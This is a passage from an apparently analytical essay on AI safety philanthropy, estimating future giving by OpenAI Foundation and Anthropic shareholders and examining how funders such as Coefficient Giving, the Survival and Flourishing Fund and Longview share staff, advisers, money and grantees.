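| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | about $220 billion |
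| Anthropic's seven founders | 13% of a company worth $900 billion, of which they give 80% | about $90 billion |
| Anthropic's other staff | An earlier estimate of $20–40 billion, raised for the higher valuation | about $60 billion |
| Total | | about $370 billion |

If the owners spent 10% a year, they would give $37 billion annually. If the companies doubled in value and the owners spent 15%, they would give over $100 billion a year. Ransohoff called this napkin math and noted that either company could stumble, as FTX had.

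The value of the founders' pledge depends mainly on Anthropic's share price. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Forbes put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, which would make the 80% pledge worth around $21 billion in total. But that estimate predated fundraising talks that nearly doubled Anthropic's valuation. The pledge does not appear to be legally binding. Other staff have committed shares that could be worth billions, and Anthropic has promised to match them.

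Some people who study giving are more cautious. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* accepts the 10% rate as not crazy but says everything depends on the value of two volatile companies. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, doubted the numbers because of the record of the Giving Pledge, under which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth. Coefficient's chief executive has cited $40 billion a year, but this shouldn't count as a second estimate because, as the technology news site TNW pointed out, it is essentially Ransohoff's model, repeated by the organisation likely to benefit most.

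Most of this money will not go to AI safety, and nearly 60% of it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which has its own staff. Advisers have more to gain from Anthropic's employees, who would give about $6 billion a year under Ransohoff's assumptions. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the $600 million would be slightly more than the combined total moved in 2025 by the funders Manifund lists.

### Thirty donors and two advisers

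Suppose 30 employees of AI companies each give $5 million a year. None of them has time to read proposals, so 15 follow one adviser and 15 follow another. The field has gained 30 donors and $150 million a year, but a project that both advisers reject gets none of that money. Each project gets only two judgements, and the second adds less if the advisers tend to make the same mistakes.

The table uses the earlier formula for judges who direct different shares of the money. *r* is the correlation between any two judges' errors.

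| How the 30 donors decide | Effective judges at *r* = 0 | At *r* = 0.2 | At *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each investigates alone | 30 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 15 follow each adviser | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 24 follow one adviser, 6 the other | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 follow each adviser, 10 investigate alone | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The loss from delegating is smaller than a fall from 30 to 2, because 30 people who work at the same few companies would probably share many errors anyway. The last row shows that if a third of the donors make their own decisions, the effective number at *r* = 0.2 rises from 1.7 to 2.6.

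These numbers measure independence, not skill. Averaging the 30 donors' own estimates at *r* = 0.2 would divide a typical donor's error variance by 4.4, whereas averaging the two advisers' would divide an adviser's by only 1.7. The advisers' average is still more accurate if their error variance is less than 38% of a donor's, or their typical error less than about 61% as large. Someone who investigates grants full-time could well be that much more accurate than an engineer who reads proposals at weekends. Following an adviser may therefore be the right choice for each donor, even though it leaves applicants with only two people to convince.

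### Donors who chose for themselves

Donors can choose their advisers, ignore them or hire different ones. Moskovitz has done all three. He and Tuna dismissed the conventional advice they got at the start, Good Ventures overruled Open Philanthropy's staff in 2024, and in 2026 he began giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons as well. Tallinn also gives through more than one process and adjusts the results. However, both have had well over a decade to form their own views, and a new donor may take years to do so.

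No donor seems to have publicly described rejecting Longview's advice or leaving Longview for another adviser. This is weak evidence that donors all agree with the advice, since they can reject it privately. Giving What We Can argues that Longview reduces grantees' reliance on a few funders by vetting projects independently and bringing in new donors. Bringing in new donors clearly does reduce that reliance, because even donors who follow the same adviser have separate fortunes, and one may keep giving after another has lost interest or gone bankrupt.

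Founders Pledge also advises donors, in its case entrepreneurs. It publishes some of its AI grants, including $500,000 for a team at FAR AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders had already backed FAR AI with $919,000 in 2025. One shared grantee is weak evidence of overlap, but donors who change advisers may still fund some of the same projects.

Applicants also lack the donor's freedom to switch advisers. Longview's American arm doesn't accept unsolicited proposals, according to Impala, although Longview has sometimes issued calls for work on particular subjects. A group outside Longview's network may never learn whether it was considered, or which donors it might have reached through Longview.

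## What the cases share and where they differ

Longview's donors share an adviser, while the funders in the earlier cases shared managers, applications, evaluators or donors. In those cases, the shared person did not always make the final decision.

| Case | What it shares with other funders | Who has the final say | Evidence of different choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | People (its chair worked at Open Philanthropy until 2023), money, and later applications | Its managers, within its host charity's limits | An Open Philanthropy grantmaker put the overlap in good applicants at about 10% |
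| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Money, and some recommenders who also judge for Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | Tracks gave very different amounts to the same applicants |
| Lightcone Commons | Applications, evaluations, people and money | Each donor, for their own money | Nobody can veto another donor's grant, but there is little public detail on who chose what |
| Coefficient Giving | Money for other funders, advice to donors, former staff | Good Ventures, for its own money | Good Ventures overruled the staff in 2024 |
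| Longview Philanthropy | Money for running costs, and a director who heads Astralis | The donor, or Longview's staff for pooled funds | It started a digital minds fund after Good Ventures declined to expand into the subject |

Money is the most common link. Moskovitz and Tuna's money has gone to all five, and Tallinn's to every one except Coefficient, as far as is publicly known. But this link is often weak. For example, neither donor picks the grants that Longview recommends to its clients.

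Most of the known dual roles, such as those of Habryka and Mowshowitz, connect funders other than Coefficient. No one is known to have made grant decisions at both Coefficient and another of these funders since 2023, when Bergal and Daniel gave up their chairs. Shared decision-makers therefore can't explain much of any agreement between the other funders' recent grants and those of Coefficient, which moved 72% of the listed money in 2025. Former staff, advice and a common background might explain more of it.

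### Ten recipients, at least five in common

Funders sometimes choose the same groups. At least five of the ten largest recipients in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, a convenient sample, have also received money from Open Philanthropy.

| Recipient | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | A grant from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1.31M | $4.5M (September 2022) |
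| Palisade Research | $1.13M | $1.84M (May 2025) |
| RAND | $1.02M | $2.5M (an earlier gift) |
| FAR AI | $0.92M | $28.7M over three years (September 2025) |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $0.78M | $1.0M (September 2023) |

Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support* gives the Lightcone figure, and its *FAR.AI* gives the FAR AI figure. Good Ventures' *Palisade Research* records the 2025 grant to Palisade, and Open Philanthropy's *Palisade Research General Support* records $1.68 million in 2024.

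Two of the five matches are less close than they appear. Good Ventures' *Training for Good* lists the Tarbell money as a grant to another organisation, for the Tarbell Fellowship and that organisation's running costs. Open Philanthropy let RAND's president decide how to spend its gift, whereas Tallinn's money was for one RAND centre. Only the grants to Palisade and FAR AI came in the same year as the round, and according to Habryka, Lightcone could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money after 2024.

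Five is a minimum, because the other recipients may have had older or private grants. Manifund counted Coefficient's grants from its public lists and could not quantify the private ones. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also says its list contains "most" of its final recommendations.

Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund or Longview could only raise the number of shared recipients. Grantable's *Palisade Research*, a summary of tax filings, lists $98,000 that the American branch of Effective Ventures gave Palisade in 2024. EA Funds was then part of Effective Ventures, so this may have been a Long-Term Future Fund grant, but the filing doesn't name a fund. Longview doesn't publish its private fund's list of recipients, and some of the ten could be on it.

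The AI Policy Institute may be a case where the funders differed. On its Manifund fundraising page, *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*, the institute names the Survival and Flourishing Fund and individual donors as the sources of its charitable money over the previous 12 months. The fund's $1.6 million was more than the institute's charitable arm spent in 2025 ($1.1 million). Coefficient may have turned the institute down, or the institute may never have asked. Some of the individual donors may have been following advice from Longview or Coefficient.

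Tarbell has a much longer list of backers. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists eleven, including Coefficient, the EA Infrastructure Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and ACX Grants, which Scott Alexander runs. Alexander was also a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, when Tarbell was among its ten largest recipients. Nobody outside the fund knows which recommenders backed Tarbell, but two of the eleven backers, ACX Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, may have relied partly on Alexander's judgment.

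Even where both funders support a group, one may give far more. FAR AI's grant from Open Philanthropy is about $9.6 million a year, roughly ten times its 2025 award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The difference is larger at Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient and $451,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both received in October 2026. If Coefficient withdrew, Epoch would still have a funder that liked its work, but that funder could not pay for most of it.

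### Why Coefficient leaves gaps

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser and Scott Alexander discussed these overlaps in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Muehlhauser had written that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually meant millions of dollars would sit unspent for another year. This confused Alexander, because he could name five groups that could each put another $10 million to good use, even by Coefficient's standards. He listed Palisade, Apollo Research, METR, MATS and Tarbell, but said he hadn't thought the examples through carefully.

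Alexander pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people, sometimes including him, for a month or two, and they move millions to groups like these because the groups seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works and is easy, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it is too hard for temporary recommenders, the fund is doing harm and should stop. He couldn't see how the fund could be doing good while Coefficient was begging for grantmakers and these groups still lacked money.

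Muehlhauser replied the next day. He declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why one that Coefficient rated highly might still have a gap in its budget:

- The group wants a wider range of funders, and other money is scarcer than Coefficient's.
- More money would do some good, but less per dollar than Coefficient requires.
- Coefficient funded the group not long ago and can't investigate every grantee's new plans every few months.
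- The group is waiting for a renewal or a larger grant, and no one has time to investigate it soon.

He added that Alexander might sometimes have heard about a gap that Coefficient had just filled. He didn't know many of the recipients of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest grants. Many others were past grantees that Coefficient was happy to fund generously. In some cases, though, he knew of "specific information that makes me bearish", and he wondered whether recommenders with more time and context would have made the same choice.

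Julia Wise, another commenter, then noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not on the scale he had in mind.

Muehlhauser's answer makes it harder to infer disagreement between funders from their grant lists. Both funders may like a group that wants other funders, has just had a grant or is waiting in a queue. They judge merit differently only for the groups that fall below Coefficient's bar and those he was pessimistic about. He named none of these groups, so nobody can check how many there are or whether his information would have changed a recommender's mind.

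Alexander also leaves out the size of the fund's budget. Another $10 million for each of five groups would cost $50 million, but recommendations in the whole 2025 round totaled $34 million. Four of the five groups received $2.75 million between them in that round, and Apollo, the fifth, isn't on the list of recipients. The recommenders could have agreed with Alexander about every group and still left most of the funding gaps unfilled.

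A commenter called Larks suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of Muehlhauser's reasons applied to each applicant. This would help most when the reason isn't about merit. For example, if recommenders learn that a group is waiting in a queue, they can decide whether to fund it during the delay.

Other commenters doubted that the queue showed a shortage of grantmakers. Marcus Abramovitch guessed that there were about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. He added that many of the 1,400 worked at companies and needed no grants. A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as cb answered that much of the work is starting new organisations, which takes far longer than reviewing a renewal. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded, and thought some grantmakers might do more good by running projects themselves.

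Whatever caused the queue, funders in a hurry have more reason to rely on one another's conclusions. Julian Hazell, who also works on Coefficient's AI grants, wrote in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier.

### When one grant depends on another

Some rules make one funder's decision directly affect another's. The Long-Term Future Fund pegged its funding bar to Open Philanthropy's, and applicants to the S-Process receive less if they have money from elsewhere. With matching pledges, money from elsewhere brings in more, since Tallinn pays only once someone else has.

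According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each applicant in 2025 could choose to receive between $0.25 and $4 from Tallinn for every dollar of outside money. The 29 groups with pledges needed about $15.4 million from other donors to collect the full $8.8 million he pledged. Four groups that chose the lowest rate accounted for $9.1 million of the $15.4 million. One of them, FAR AI, needed $2.9 million from other donors to collect $719,000. If payments from Coefficient count as outside money, one year of its grant to FAR AI would more than cover that $2.9 million, and the pledge would reward FAR AI for a funder it already had.

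### Funders with fewer shared staff

Schmidt Sciences mainly funds academics and has fewer known staff links to the five cases, though JueYan Zhang of the Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on its advisory board. It also shares recipients with the others. Epoch AI, for example, lists Schmidt Sciences as a funder alongside Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Tallinn personally. Epoch also received $200,000 through Manifund from Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the FTX Future Fund. Schmidt Sciences paid for a trial of a set of open mathematics problems, whereas Coefficient's largest grants were for Epoch's general costs.

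Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with several philanthropic partners, including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. The Meridian Institute managed the fund until 2025, when the institute began closing and the four companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took over. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that shared more than $5 million. The announcement calls the review rigorous but doesn't name the reviewers, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them also work for other funders.

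Three of the 11 recipients, FAR AI, SecureBio and the University of Toronto, are also on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, though the university's grants were apparently for different projects. The other eight, which include Morgan State University, the California Institute of Technology and the British company Faculty AI, are not on that list. So Tallinn helped pay for two sets of grants that went mostly to different recipients. This is partly because the AI Safety Fund had asked for work on specific subjects, such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents, which suited laboratories and security firms that might never have applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

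A stronger test would be to send the same applications to reviewers outside this circle. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project could take part, since a government body runs it. If its reviewers and Coefficient's ranked the proposals similarly, shared staff would be an unlikely explanation for the agreement.

### Agreement that begins before anyone is hired

Funders could also agree because they all hire from one part of a divided field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the divide between safety researchers, who worry about losing control of advanced systems, and ethics researchers, who study present harms such as bias. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped co-authorship, leaving out authors with only one paper.

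They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same side. Their separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) produce exactly that total if one counts only links between authors who each belong wholly to one side. That count leaves out authors who had worked on both, who made up 51% of the network. The divide is still large, because randomly pairing the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors would put only about half of the links within one side.

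Roytburg and Miller also reported that contact between the safety and ethics sides depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two sides. But the figure was still 53% when the researchers shuffled these labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide.

The two sides also look for different kinds of evidence. Safety researchers often attack a model to make it fail, while ethics researchers audit how a deployed system treats people. Grantmakers who all trained on the safety side would therefore start with shared standards of evidence, one of Haas's four elements, even if no two of them had worked for the same funder.

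Some hiring draws on a narrow group. Muehlhauser said that people straight out of university could make good grantmakers and named four whom his team had hired early in their careers. One reader, Jenna Parr, replied that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. Four people are a small sample, and neither university teaches a single view of AI, but Coefficient could have hired them without looking far beyond its usual circles.

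The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track shows that bringing in people with other interests can change which groups a funder supports. In 2025 three groups received money from that track and nothing from the rest of the panel: the AI & Democracy Foundation, a collaboration with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, and Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University. Together they received $506,000, more than a quarter of the track's budget. This figure probably overstates the disagreement, because some of the other recommenders may have liked these groups but left them to the Fairness Track.

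Roytburg and Miller say that separate funding, conferences and university departments help keep the sides apart. They measured co-authorship, not money, so funders may have helped create the divide or may have inherited it. Either way, when Coefficient agrees with funders with which it shares no decision-makers, a common background seems a better explanation than dual roles. That background would remain even if rules restricted who may work where.

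### What each remedy can do

| Remedy | Link it weakens | Links it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Barring dual roles | A shared decision-maker | Former staff, advisers, common beliefs |
| Matching outside donors | Dependence on one source of money | Shared managers and advisers |
| Rotating recommenders | One person's lasting influence | The same donor and recruiting circle |
| Separate tracks | One panel's control of all the money | The same donor and applications |
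| Disclosure | None directly | All of them, though outsiders can see them |

A ban on dual roles is the most direct way to stop one person from rejecting the same applicant twice. EA Funds never quite adopted one. Even a strict ban on shared decision-makers would not have stopped the Transformative AI Fund from hiring its head from Astralis or taking on Parikh as an adviser.

Donation matching addresses funding, and its effect depends on whose donations are eligible. Open Philanthropy excluded the largest donors from its match in 2023, which seems worth copying. But finding many small donors takes time, and the EA Infrastructure Fund left much of its match unused.

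Rotation and separate tracks can address shared beliefs, which the other remedies mostly can't, but only if the new people think differently and have enough money to direct. The Fairness Track, which directed about 5% of the 2025 total, chose some unusual recipients.

Disclosure doesn't remove the links, but it lets donors and applicants judge how much they matter. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises quarterly reports that explain a sample of the new fund's grants. Private grants will be included only in the totals, and the first report is due by the end of 2026. Giving What We Can approached eight evaluators of work on global catastrophic risks in 2026, but only Longview's nuclear weapons fund was ready for assessment. It plans to evaluate others, including the Transformative AI Fund, in early 2027.
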